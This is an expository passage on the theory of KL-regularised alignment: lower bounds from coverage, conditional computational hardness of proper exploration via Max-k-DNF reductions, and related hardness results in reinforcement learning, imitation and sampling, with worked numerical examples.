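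The best value of the objective is at least 1/2, and a policy's value is at most its probability of giving the good response. The copy therefore reaches regret 1/4 in at most half of its runs. The real algorithm must do so in three quarters of its runs, so the two must receive different answers in at least a quarter of runs. This happens only if a query uncovers the good response.

Each label spent on a guessed response uncovers it with probability at most 1/(Y − 1). For a sampling query, the proof distinguishes two cases. If the overlap is at most β, then exp(s/β) is at most e, and the chance of success is at most e·p. If the overlap is larger, which happens with probability at most exp(−β²d/2), the proof generously counts the query as a certain success. Each sampling query therefore succeeds with probability at most

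e·p + exp(−β²d/2),

which is about 0.00017 in the example. If the learner labels only a negligible share of all possible responses, it needs at least 0.25/0.00017, or about 1,500 sampling queries.

The estimate "of the order of 22,000" leaves out this constant. Working through the proof shows only that at least about 1,500 queries are needed, while 30,500 draws from the reference policy are enough. A more careful proof could narrow the gap, but the theorem is about how the number of queries grows as β shrinks and coverage gets worse. In general, the lower bound can't be improved by more than a polynomial factor, because SpannerSampling needs only about C_cov draws times a polynomial in the other quantities.

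The 2 in exp(1/(2β)) comes from the KL penalty. A policy that always gives the good response incurs a penalty of β·log(1/p), which is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in the example, or half the reward. If the reference probability were exp(−1/β), the penalty would cancel the entire reward. The best possible value would then be only 0.035, and a learner could reach regret 1/4 by leaving the reference policy unchanged.

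In their introduction, Foster and colleagues give the bound as min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}, omitting the 2 in the exponent's denominator. When coverage is very poor, this is much larger than the bound the theorem proves. At β = 0.05, the exponential would be 485 million instead of 22,026.

### Who pays for coverage, and in what

The lower bound for online DPO also grows as coverage worsens, but it is a bound on the number of labels and applies to particular passive algorithms. The new bound is on the number of draws and applies to every algorithm in the framework, including active ones and those that filter responses before labelling them. Poor coverage increases both the draws and the labels that online DPO needs, but it increases only the draws for a learner that labels only unfamiliar responses.

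XPO draws only two responses per round and needs roughly d²/ε² labels, which may seem to contradict the theorem. With β = 0.01, d = 10⁶ features and ε = 1/4, XPO needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ labels, ignoring constants, while the theorem requires on the order of e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) sampling queries if C* is large enough.

The missing draws occur in the step where XPO chooses its next policy. Its exploration bonus contains the normaliser log Z_θ, which depends on the features of every response the reference policy can give, including the good response the learner has not yet seen. A learner that can only sample cannot compute this normaliser, and its estimates miss the good response until a draw produces it.

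The learner here can need far fewer labels than draws only because linear features let it infer a great deal from a few labels. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) includes a lower bound for KL-regularised problems without that structure. The construction gives reward 1 to a random set of responses, so a label on one response reveals almost nothing about the others. Any algorithm that sees rewards only for complete responses then needs a number of labels, or reward evaluations, proportional to coverage.

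Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for token-level linear softmax models. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. This reward is not linear in the features, so XPO's guarantee does not apply. To get the error rate below ε, a learner may need a number of labels inversely proportional to the base model's probability of giving the correct response on its hardest fraction ε of prompts.

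In the worst case, that number grows as kᴺ for a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. If a checker can also test whether each partial response is correct so far, the number grows only as N·k, because the learner can find the correct response one token at a time instead of guessing all of it at once. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of ten, this reduces the number from ten billion to 100.

Theorem 2.1 is also a worst-case result. The hidden-response problem gives the learner no hints, whereas a task in which many responses earn partial credit would give hints long before the learner found the best one. The bound's practical importance also depends on its size. At β = 0.1, it is at most of the order of 148 queries, which is no obstacle. At β = 0.05, many developers could afford to draw 22,000 responses to one prompt. At β = 0.02, with 125,000 features and sufficiently poor coverage,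 the bound is of the order of 72 billion queries.

### What the learner can see

The theorem relies on no unproven conjecture about computation, and it holds even for a learner with unlimited computation between queries. Each query takes at least one step, so the bound also applies to running time.

The lower bound assumes that the learner can observe the model only through the responses it draws and their features. A developer with the model's weights can also compute the probability of every possible next token after any text, which *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) calls "prefix logit" access. The paper distinguishes this from access that returns only sampled tokens, which is closer to what a closed commercial model offers.

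In an appendix, Foster and colleagues consider an oracle that returns the log-probability log π_θ(y | x) along with each response drawn from π_θ. They say lower bounds may be harder to prove for this oracle, because log-probabilities can carry more information than features, and they leave the question to future work.

The hidden-response problem itself shows how serious the difficulty is. For the null response,

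log π_θ(null) = log(1 − p) − log(1 − p + p·exp(s/β)).

A learner that knows this number exactly can solve for the overlap s. It can find p with one query at θ = 0, then find every coordinate of θ⋆ with one query along each of the d axes. This takes 8,001 queries in the example, and the learner never has to see the good response. At β = 0.02 it takes 125,001 queries instead of billions. The proof therefore fails for learners with exact log-probabilities, although another construction might still give a similar bound.

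Exactness matters because the log-probability becomes much less sensitive to θ as β falls. Moving θ along one axis typically changes the log-probability by about 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.05, but only by about 2 × 10⁻¹² at β = 0.02. Since 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 at about the seventh decimal place, it would lose the change at β = 0.02 entirely.

For a linear softmax over whole responses, assuming such an oracle also removes much of the difficulty, since computing log π_θ requires the normaliser that XPO lacks when it can only sample. The assumption is realistic for token-level policies, because a model computes each token's probability as it generates text.

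The learner gets much less information from the reference policy's log-probabilities alone. The reference probability of the null response is 1 − p whichever response is the good one, so knowing it does not help the learner find θ⋆. The learner could query the reference probabilities of specific other responses, but it would have to check a sizeable share of all Y.

If responses are strings of tokens, a developer who can read the reference policy's next-token probabilities can find the good response without waiting to sample it by chance. The good response must at some point depart from the null response, and there the reference policy gives a small but nonzero probability to a different token. The developer can follow that token to the good response.

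Related lower bounds do not settle whether coverage remains necessary when the learner has richer access to the base model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage even when the learner can evaluate the base model's probabilities as well as sample from it. However, it studies a different problem, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and needs no outside labels. It also shows that adaptive sampling or deliberate exploration can avoid the bound.

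In the lower bound by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the base model and the features are fixed before the correct responses are chosen, so even complete knowledge of the base model would not help. But the bound is on the number of labels under an all-or-nothing reward, and cannot show whether a learner that needs few labels must still draw many samples. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves bounds that grow exponentially with response length for a sampler that can query a reward model on partial responses. That sampler, too, has access only to sampled tokens, not their probabilities. As of October 2026, it appears to be open whether some version of Theorem 2.1 holds for learners with access to log-probabilities.

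## The conditional proof that proper exploration is computationally hard

The hidden-response bound might fail for a learner that can read exact log-probabilities. Foster and colleagues prove another impossibility result that holds even for such a learner, but it depends on an unproved conjecture and covers only proper exploration, in which every labelled response is an unfiltered draw from some policy π_θ in the class. Both results appear in their paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory.

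### The theorem and its two budgets

Theorem 4.1 concerns problems with R_max = 1 in which θ ranges over a cube, so that each of its d entries lies between −1 and 1. If the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no proper algorithm can reach regret ε with probability at least 1 − δ on all these problems while keeping to both of these budgets:

| Resource | Budget |
|---|---|
| Labels | Polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ |
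| Running time, including sampling queries | Polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ |

The label budget depends on 1/β and the time budget on exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, 1/β is 20 and exp(1/β) is about 485 million. The coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β), so a learner has time to draw from the reference policy until it finds the responses that matter, but has far too few labels for all those draws.

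An algorithm can stay within either the label budget or the computation budget alone. XPO needs few labels, and a learner that labels every response it draws from the reference policy needs little computation per label. SpannerSampling stays within both budgets, but it is improper, because it inspects responses before deciding which to label.

The theorem holds even if the learner has the strong oracle and a projection oracle, which returns the point in the parameter set closest to any given vector. For a cube, projection only clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1, so the parameter set itself is easy to work with.

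### Turning a formula into an alignment problem

The proof starts from Max-k-DNF, the puzzle of satisfying as many "and" clauses as possible. Take a small formula with three variables and four clauses of two variables each, so that k = 2:

- x₁ and x₂
- x₁ and not x₃
- not x₂ and x₃
- x₂ and not x₃

The last two clauses contradict each other, so no assignment satisfies more than three. The only assignment that satisfies three makes x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false.

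Foster and colleagues build an alignment problem with a single prompt from such a formula. Each clause becomes one possible response, and there is one extra "null" response. The reference policy gives the null response probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the remaining exp(−1/β) equally among the clause responses.

The feature vector φ(y) of a response y has one entry per variable. For a clause response, the entry is +1/k if the clause requires the variable to be true, −1/k if it requires the variable to be false, and 0 otherwise. For the null response, every entry is 0. An assignment is a corner of the cube, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The hidden parameter θ⋆ is the assignment that satisfies the most clauses, and the reward for a response is ⟨θ⋆, φ(y)⟩.

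With β = 0.1 and k = 2, the four-clause formula gives this problem:

| Response | Features | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | (0, 0, 0) | 0.99995 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (½, ½, 0) | 0.000011 | 1 |
| x₁ and not x₃ | (½, 0, −½) | 0.000011 | 1 |
| not x₂ and x₃ | (0, −½, ½) | 0.000011 | −1 |
| x₂ and not x₃ | (0, ½, −½) | 0.000011 | 1 |

The rewards are linear in the features, so realizability holds. One of the rewards is negative, which the framework doesn't allow, but Foster and colleagues fix this by rescaling the features and adding a constant feature. This changes only a constant in the argument.

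The policy π_θ multiplies each response's reference weight by exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β). If θ is the assignment (+, +, −), each of the three satisfied clauses has an inner product of 1, so its weight is multiplied by e¹⁰. This cancels the e⁻¹⁰ in its reference probability and leaves a weight of ¼. The three weights sum to 0.75, and the null response has a weight of almost 1, so a learner drawing from π_θ gets a clause response with probability 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43.

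The assignment (−, −, −) satisfies none of the four clauses. Three have one literal right and one wrong, so their inner products are 0 and their weights don't change. The remaining clause has both literals wrong, so its weight shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰. The total probability of a clause response is about 0.000034, slightly lower than under the reference policy.

| Policy | Clauses satisfied | Probability of a clause response |
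|---|---|---|
| (+, +, −) | 3 | 0.43 |
| Any of five other assignments | 1 | 0.20 |
| (−, +, +) or (−, −, −) | 0 | 0.000034 |
| Reference policy, θ = 0 | – | 0.000045 |

A policy in the class therefore produces clause responses often only if its parameter encodes an assignment that satisfies many clauses. Lemma G.2 makes this precise for every formula and every θ in the cube, provided β is at most about 1.44. Write M(θ) for the probability that π_θ gives a clause response. Then

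M(θ⋆) ≥ ½ · (share of clauses that θ⋆ satisfies),

M(θ) ≤ 2 · [(share of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy) + exp(−1/(βk))].

The exponential term in the upper bound accounts for parameters that only partly satisfy clauses. In the example, θ = (0, 0, −1) sets only x₃, to false, and fully satisfies no clause. Two clauses still have an inner product of ½ with θ, so the policy gives a clause response about once in 300 draws, far more often than the reference policy does. The proof chooses β small enough to make such parameters useless.

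Lemma G.3 connects this probability to regret. Regret equals β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), and Pinsker's inequality limits how far two distributions with a small KL divergence can differ on any event. Applied to the event of giving a clause response, it yields

regret of π ≥ β · (probability of a clause response under π − M(θ⋆))².

In the example, a policy with regret of at most 0.001 must give clause responses with probability within 0.1 of 0.43, so at least 0.33. The only parameters that achieve this have the signs (+, +, −). Anyone who finds such a policy in the class can therefore read the best assignment from the signs of its parameters.

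### Running the learner on rewards of zero

The construction alone doesn't give a fast algorithm for Max-k-DNF, because an alignment algorithm needs rewards to run, and the true rewards depend on θ⋆, the unknown solution to the Max-k-DNF instance. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by answering every reward query with 0.

Suppose a proper alignment algorithm uses at most T labels and succeeds with probability at least ¾. The puzzle solver runs it on the problem built from the formula. Whenever the algorithm requests a draw from π_θ, the solver uses the list of clauses to compute the probability of every response, then draws one. Whenever the algorithm requests a label, the solver draws the response the same way and reports a reward of 0. The solver keeps every θ used for labelling and the final θ.

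At the end, the solver picks the stored θ with the largest M(θ), takes its signs as an assignment, and counts how many clauses that assignment satisfies.

This works because a reward of 0 is correct for the null response. If M(θ) is at most 1/(4T) for every policy used for labelling, the chance of drawing any clause response over T labels is at most ¼. When none is drawn, every reported reward is correct, so the algorithm behaves as it would on the real problem. Even allowing for the algorithm's own failures, it finds a policy with low regret often enough for the proof, and Lemmas G.2 and G.3 convert that policy into a good assignment.

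If M(θ) was instead larger than 1/(4T) for some policy used for labelling, the false rewards may have corrupted the rest of the run. The solver doesn't need the rest of the run, though, because the signs of that θ already satisfy at least roughly a 1/(8T) fraction of the clauses (Lemma G.2).

Lemma G.1 combines these cases. Let a be a share of clauses, and set

β = 1/(k² log(16/a)) and ε = β · a²/16.

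The hedging term exp(−1/(βk)) becomes (a/16)ᵏ, and the error allowed by Lemma G.3 becomes √(ε/β) = a/4. Requiring T to be at most 2ᵏ keeps the hedging term small compared with 1/(8T). Under this limit, if some assignment satisfies at least a fraction a of the clauses, then with probability at least ¼ the solver finds one that satisfies more than a fraction a/(16T). The solver answers "yes" when it finds such an assignment and "no" otherwise.

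The solver's "yes" answers are always right because it counts the satisfied clauses before answering. The conjecture also concerns randomized algorithms that never accept an unsatisfiable formula but may miss a satisfiable one up to half the time.

The solver knows the whole formula, so it can also report log π_θ(y) exactly with every draw. Foster and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore holds when the learner sees these log-probabilities. In the hidden-response problem, the learner could use the log-probability of the null response to determine how close θ was to θ⋆. Here log π_θ depends only on θ and the clauses, and the learner is already allowed to know all the clauses.

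The argument relies on proper exploration at the step where a clause response receives a label. A proper learner will probably get a clause response labelled only by using a θ with a large M(θ), which contains a good assignment. An improper learner can sample from the reference policy, discard every null response, and label the first clause response. A reward of 0 for that response would usually be false, and the solver would not have found a good assignment.

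The improper learner does very well on the real problem. In the four-clause example, a reward of 1 for "x₁ and x₂" shows that the first two entries of θ⋆ are +1, and a reward of 1 for "x₁ and not x₃" gives the third. Any two of the clause responses determine θ⋆, except the last two in the table, whose features are exact opposites. The learner needs two labels and about 59,000 draws on average.

The answer came from the source of reward, so this isn't a fast algorithm for Max-k-DNF. A proper learner has access to the same rewards, but it must find a θ that produces clause responses before it can observe those rewards. This is easy with three variables, since six of the eight assignments produce a clause response at least a fifth of the time. The proof requires formulas for which good assignments are rare and hard to find.

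### Why a small approximation gap is not enough

Lemma G.1 only distinguishes formulas whose best assignment satisfies a fraction a of the clauses from those whose best assignment satisfies less than a/(16T). Max-k-DNF must therefore be hard to approximate even within a factor of 16T. Since ε shrinks with a², and T may be any polynomial in 1/ε, this factor can grow as any fixed power of 1/a.

Foster and colleagues found no existing result of this kind, so they built one from a theorem in Chan's *Approximation Resistance from Pairwise-Independent Subgroups* (2016) about a broader class of puzzles. In these puzzles, each constraint involves k variables and accepts only some patterns of true and false. For certain constraints that accept at most 2k of the 2ᵏ patterns, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints or only a share of about 2k/2ᵏ, roughly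 what random guessing achieves.

Earlier NP-hardness results reached a share of 2^(O(√k))/2ᵏ, and the best known algorithms achieve a constant times k/2ᵏ, so Chan closed the gap up to a constant factor. Others had proved hardness at the same threshold, but only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. Chan's result does not assume it, so the alignment theorem depends on only one conjecture.

Foster and colleagues turn each constraint into "and" clauses by writing one clause for every pattern of values the constraint accepts. Each constraint has ten variables and accepts at most 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns. An assignment that satisfies the constraint matches exactly one of the accepted patterns. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, it satisfies about 1 in 20 of the new clauses. If no assignment satisfies more than about 2% of the constraints, the best one satisfies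 about 1 in 1,024 of the clauses.

A step called serial repetition then widens the gap. It forms a new formula by joining every ordered list of t clauses with "and". An assignment that satisfied a share s of the old clauses satisfies a share sᵗ of the new ones:

| Repetitions t | Best share, formulas with a good assignment | Best share, the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1 million |
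| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |

If t grows in proportion to log d, the larger share can be set to 1/d, which makes the smaller about 1/d^2.3. This exponent rises to 3.8 if the starting constraints have 20 variables each, and to 7.5 if they have 50. For any fixed power c, the construction can therefore produce formulas for which it is hard to tell whether the best share is 1/d or 1/dᶜ (Theorem G.2).

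The repeated clauses have length k proportional to log d, and no construction with a fixed k could work. A random assignment satisfies a clause of k literals with probability at least 1/2ᵏ, so there is always an assignment that satisfies at least that share of the clauses. For the best assignment's share to be as low as 1/dᶜ, k must be at least c · log₂ d. Short clauses would also help a proper learner that guessed at random. Random corners of the cube satisfy about 1 in 2ᵏ clauses on average, so the learner could expect to see a clause response after about 2ᵏ labels.

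### Why the proof needs more than P ≠ NP

Hardness proofs often assume only that P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-hard problems such as 3SAT have no polynomial-time algorithm. This proof needs a stronger assumption because its reduction takes longer than polynomial time.

With a = 1/d and k proportional to log d, the formula for β makes 1/β proportional to log³ d. An alignment algorithm that runs in time polynomial in exp(1/β) may then take exp(C · log³ d) steps for some constant C. This is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any power of d but slower than exp(d^η) for any η > 0. Serial repetition also produces a quasi-polynomial number of clauses, because it lists every combination of about log d of the original clauses.

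A quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3SAT would contradict the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, but not P ≠ NP. After the losses in the reductions, the hypothesis still rules out algorithms for the repeated Max-k-DNF problem that run in time polynomial in exp(d^η) and the number of clauses, for some small η that depends on the gap. Since exp(C · log³ d) is smaller than exp(d^η) for large enough d, the proof excludes every proper algorithm that meets the label budget and runs in quasi-polynomial time on these problems.

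### Exploration must be proper, but the output need not be

Theorem 4.1 restricts only the policies from which the learner draws responses to label. The learner may return any policy that can be sampled from efficiently, so the theorem still applies to a learner that explores properly and then adds, say, a filter to its final model. The paper's abstract refers to training-time interventions that "produce proper policies", which is easy to misread as a restriction on the trained model.

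The misreading may also come from the order of the proof. Theorem G.1, which Foster and colleagues prove first, does require the output to lie in the class as well. The puzzle solver needs this because it reads an assignment from the signs of the final θ, which an arbitrary policy doesn't have.

Lemma G.4 then removes the requirement by behaviour cloning, which trains one model to imitate another from samples. The learner draws responses from its improper output policy and finds the θ that makes those responses most likely. For linear softmax policies the log-likelihood is concave, so gradient ascent finds this θ efficiently. This step needs no labels because the policy it copies has already been trained on them. If a fast proper explorer with an improper output existed, cloning would give it a proper output and keep it fast, which Theorem G.1 rules out.

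Imitation is imperfect, so the original algorithm needs a smaller regret target than the final one. The proof bounds the resulting loss in terms of √d and the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability. In the four-clause example, this logarithm is only 11.4, although the probability is about 1 in 88,000. Both budgets remain polynomial with losses of this size.

A learner that explores improperly can still return a proper policy. For example, the learner that found θ⋆ from two filtered responses can return π_θ⋆, which belongs to the class. The best policy is a linear softmax policy throughout the construction, and a learner that knew θ⋆ could sample from it immediately. The difficulty is finding θ⋆ by sampling from other policies in the class.

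Theorem G.1 holds even if the running time may grow polynomially with the number of responses. A learner with that much time can list every response, read all the features and compute the normaliser Z_θ exactly. In the clause problem, it can therefore know the whole formula and still have no fast way to choose a θ. In the hidden-response theorem, by contrast, the learner could not know the features of the good response until a query revealed them. The same reasoning shows that minimising XPO's objective must be hard in the worst case even with exact values of the objective, so the missing normaliser is not XPO's only difficulty.

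### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, and its hard problems have extremely small values of β. If the number of labels grows in proportion to d/(βε), the construction needs k to be roughly 10 · log d. With 10,000 features, k is then about 92 and β is about 0.00001, so a budget of exp(1/β) steps is about e^100,000. An algorithm could try all 2^10,000 (about e^6,900) assignments within that budget. The number of assignments exceeds exp(1/β) only beyond about 370,000 features.

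The conjecture guarantees hardness only at much larger sizes. Chan's reduction turns a 3SAT formula with n variables into a puzzle of size about nᵏ, where k is the number of variables per constraint. With 30 variables per constraint, the hypothesis excludes running times only up to about exp(d^(1/30)). Ignoring constants, this overtakes exp(log³ d) when d is around 10²⁴⁸. Smaller problems may also be hard, and a tighter proof might show it, but this proof gives no useful estimate of the running time at realistic sizes.

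The proof also requires extreme accuracy. The optimal value in these problems is at most β · log 2, because the clause responses together weigh at most slightly more than the null response. Leaving the reference policy unchanged therefore gives regret of at most about 0.69β. In the small example, that regret is 0.056. With 10,000 features and a best assignment that satisfies 1 in 10,000 clauses, the gain from alignment is about 10⁻⁹, and the proof requires regret below 10⁻¹⁴. By contrast, the hidden-response theorem applies to regret of ¼. Theorem 4.1 does not rule out a fast, proper and label-efficient algorithm for a fixed accuracy such as 0.1.

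The features are also artificial. They encode formulas designed so that no fast search can solve them, and nothing suggests that a language model's internal vectors have this structure. A proper learner might therefore do well on the problems developers meet in practice. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee for proper exploration based only on linear rewards, bounded features and realizability. Such a guarantee would need a further assumption about the features or the reference policy.

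Using a single prompt strengthens the theorem in one respect, because the problem would be hard even for a learner that does not have to generalise across prompts. But it leaves out the possibility that, when many prompts share features, labels on an easy prompt could reveal entries of θ⋆ that matter for a hard one. The theorem is also restricted to a cube, because the reduction needs corners that correspond to true/false assignments. The cube's longest vectors have length √d, whereas the hidden-response theorem used a ball of radius 1, and the clause construction does not carry over directly to that ball.

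The theorem relies on the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption. If the hypothesis were proved false, the theorem would no longer show that proper exploration is hard, though proper exploration might still be hard for another reason.

A proper learner can also avoid the hardness result by exceeding the label budget. If it labels a few times exp(1/β) draws from the reference policy, those draws will include clause responses without any search for a good θ. The solver's threshold a/(16T) then becomes so small that the reduction no longer separates the two kinds of formula. At β = 0.1 this takes tens of thousands of labels, which an automatic checker could supply cheaply but human annotators could not. At β = 0.02, exp(1/β) is about 5 × 10²¹, which is more labels than either could supply.

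## Hardness proofs for reinforcement learning, imitation and other alignment problems

The Max-k-DNF proof covers only proper exploration, but proofs about related learning problems suggest that this restriction is not the source of the gap between the data and the computation required. Several of these proofs rule out fast learners of every kind, including improper ones, on problems where a modest amount of data contains enough information.

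### Reinforcement learning with linear values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes decisions in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which may bring a reward and leads to a new state. The horizon H is the maximum number of steps, and the optimal value of a state is the highest expected total reward the agent can collect from that state onward.

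In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kane, Lovett and colleagues studied MDPs whose optimal values are linear in d known features. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial number of samples is enough for such problems. Kane and colleagues proved that no randomised algorithm can find a policy within ¼ of the optimal value in time polynomial in d, unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, every NP problem, including 3SAT, has a polynomial-time randomised algorithm.

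Their proof starts from a 3SAT formula with at most one solution. Each state assigns true or false to every variable. The learner sees a clause that the current assignment violates and must flip one of its three variables. If the clause is "p or not q or r", the current assignment must make p false, q true and r false. The solution must differ from it on at least one of the three, so some flip always leads closer to the solution. The proof sets the rewards so that the optimal value is linear in a manageable number of features, with the solution hidden in the coefficients.

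The learner earns a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time, it earns a reward with such a small probability that a polynomial-time learner almost certainly receives only zeros. A 3SAT solver can therefore run the learner on the formula and give it zero rewards until it finds the solution, much as Foster and colleagues' solver does with Max-k-DNF.

The hardness proof depends on the reward being random. If the learner received the tiny expected reward every time, it could work out from a single reward how far it was from the solution. With deterministic rewards, an earlier algorithm solves the problem in about dH steps.

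Under the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 2022 paper also rules out some quasi-polynomial running times. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised this to an exponential bound. In the older construction, a learner that played quasi-polynomially many times had a decent chance of seeing an informative reward. The new one makes the final reward exponentially rare by forcing the learner to make many flips in each round. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, the lower bound is exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)), while known algorithms take about exp(min(d, √H)).

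In both papers, the learner succeeds if it finds any policy with a high enough value, so the proofs cover improper learners. The learner can also query the next state, reward and features for any state and action. But these MDPs have no reference policy or KL penalty, so the theorems do not directly apply to KL-regularised alignment.

### Is exploration harder than prediction?

Many hardness proofs in reinforcement learning also imply that ordinary supervised learning is hard. But neural networks routinely learn from labelled examples, so these proofs may have little relevance to practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked, in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, whether exploration is harder than prediction.

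In a block MDP, the agent sees a rich observation, such as an image, generated by one of a few hidden states. An unknown function maps observations to hidden states. The number of episodes a learner needs is polynomial in the size of the hidden MDP and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but the known general algorithms take time that grows with the number of candidates itself.

The proof uses a cryptography problem called Learning Parities with Noise (LPN), in which the task is to find a secret string of bits. Each sample includes a random set of positions and a label for whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. The label is wrong with probability ½ − δ.

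In a simplified version of the construction, each observation contains a noisy parity that is also flipped whenever the hidden state is 1. In a prediction problem, the learner also gets labels, which might agree with the hidden state 75% of the time. Adding the label to the parity cancels the hidden state, and with δ = 0.01 the resulting answer is right 50.5% of the time. An explorer has no labels and can only combine two observations from the same episode. This also cancels the hidden state but compounds the noise, so with the same δ the answer is right only 50.02% of the time.

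Golowich and colleagues assume that, at these high noise levels, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any power of 1/δ. They conclude that, for any fixed power, exploration in some block MDPs takes longer than prediction by at least that power of the problem's size. This theorem concerns exploration without a reward, where the goal is to find policies that together reach every hidden state.

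A second theorem covers learners that do seek reward. Even with an oracle that solves prediction problems, they need exponential time unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom permutations exist, which are ways of scrambling data that fast algorithms cannot distinguish from random ones. In the hard MDPs, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so the learner has no useful labels to ask the oracle to predict.

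### What changes when the transitions are known

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends a token, so the learner knows in advance which state each action leads to. Foster and colleagues point out that this makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, in which the learner picks one whole response to each prompt.

For language models, known transitions remove the obstacle in the second theorem by Golowich and colleagues, because different sequences of tokens lead to different texts. They show that exploration reduces to prediction in block MDPs that have deterministic transitions or only one step. But neither reduction gives a fast algorithm for language models. The one-step reduction explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, which is infeasible when the actions are whole responses. The deterministic one assumes a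 small number of hidden states, and there is no obvious way to sort texts into a few groups whose members behave alike.

Known, deterministic transitions are not enough in general either. The MDPs in both papers by Kane and colleagues have such transitions, so the learner knows exactly what each flip does, but it still cannot efficiently find the right sequence of flips.

In other settings, it does help to assume that the transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, a 2023 paper on these "linear MDPs", gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has sublinear regret. But the assumption fits text badly. Every combination of a text and a next token leads to a different new text, so describing the transitions linearly would need at least as many features as there are combinations.

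Foster and colleagues give a positive result that uses the structure of text. If the optimal policy is a linear softmax at each token, their multi-turn algorithm needs polynomially many labels, and the amount of sampling it does depends on token-level coverage. The result extends to other MDPs in which the KL-regularised optimal value is linear and the learner can return to states it has already visited.

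This is compatible with Kane and colleagues' result because the two rely on different linearity assumptions. In Kane and colleagues' three-action MDPs, a reference policy that chooses at random has token-level coverage of at most 3, and the learner can return to any state. But there the ordinary optimal value is linear, whereas the algorithm needs the regularised optimal value to be linear. Foster and colleagues compare the role of β to that of a minimum gap between the best action and the others, which earlier work had used to get efficient algorithms. Kane and colleagues also name such a gap as an assumption that could restore efficiency.

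### Imitation when no model in the class is right

Computational hardness can also arise without exploration. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found a computational-statistical gap in plain imitation, where the learner receives example texts and never chooses what to label. The difficulty comes from misspecification, meaning that no model in the class exactly matches the source of the texts.

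Error here means squared Hellinger distance. If a quality score lies between 0 and 1, the average score of the generated text falls below the source's by at most the square root of this error. Suppose the best model in the class has error 0.0001 and the texts are 1,000 tokens long. Next-token prediction can multiply the error by roughly the length, to 0.1, which allows the average score to fall by up to 0.32. A method that multiplied the error by only 10 would limit the drop to 0.03.

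With unlimited computation, the ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant at any length. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of losses over tokens must have a factor proportional to the length. They also prove that if LPN is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm for token-level linear softmax models can achieve a factor that grows much more slowly than every power of the length.

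This proof also covers improper learners, because it lets the learner return any policy it can sample from quickly. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a factor of, say, the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm for two-token vocabularies that learns the text in blocks of K tokens and reduces the factor from H to about H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any constant K, but the running time rises steeply as K grows.

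The hardness result also does not apply if the learner can see the source's probabilities for each token. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one often has these probabilities, while one who trains on human writing does not.

When the source does belong to the class, gradient ascent learns a linear softmax model in polynomial time, with an error of about d/n from n texts. Foster and colleagues' hard problems satisfy realizability, so misspecification cannot be the reason proper exploration is hard.

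### Sampling when the reward is already known

Some difficulty can remain even when there is nothing to learn about the reward. When the reward is the base model's own log-probability, as in the self-improvement problem of Huang and colleagues, the closed form for the optimum becomes

π⋆(y | x) proportional to π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 11, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 2,048 times as likely. As β falls to zero, π⋆ puts all its probability on the most likely response (or responses, if there is a tie). For an autoregressive model, finding that response is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of any given response is easy. Exploration cannot help with this, because the rewards are already known.

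Huang and colleagues' coverage-based lower bound differs from computational hardness results because it concerns the number of queries and needs no complexity conjecture. It shows that, without adaptive sampling or deliberate exploration, no method does better in the worst case than drawing a fixed number of responses per prompt, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on the results.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* treats the general problem of sampling from a reference policy reweighted by a known function, which for KL-regularised alignment is exp(r/β). The paper shows that exact value functions would make the problem tractable. Here, the value V of a partial response is the average weight of the completions the reference policy would give it. The optimal policy then chooses its next token a according to

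π⋆(a | text so far) = π_ref(a | text so far) · V(text so far, a) / V(text so far).

For example, suppose the reference policy begins with each of two tokens half the time, and completions have an average weight of 3 after the first token and 1 after the second. The optimal policy then picks the first token with probability 0.75. A developer with exact values could generate from π⋆ token by token, so the hard part is computing them.

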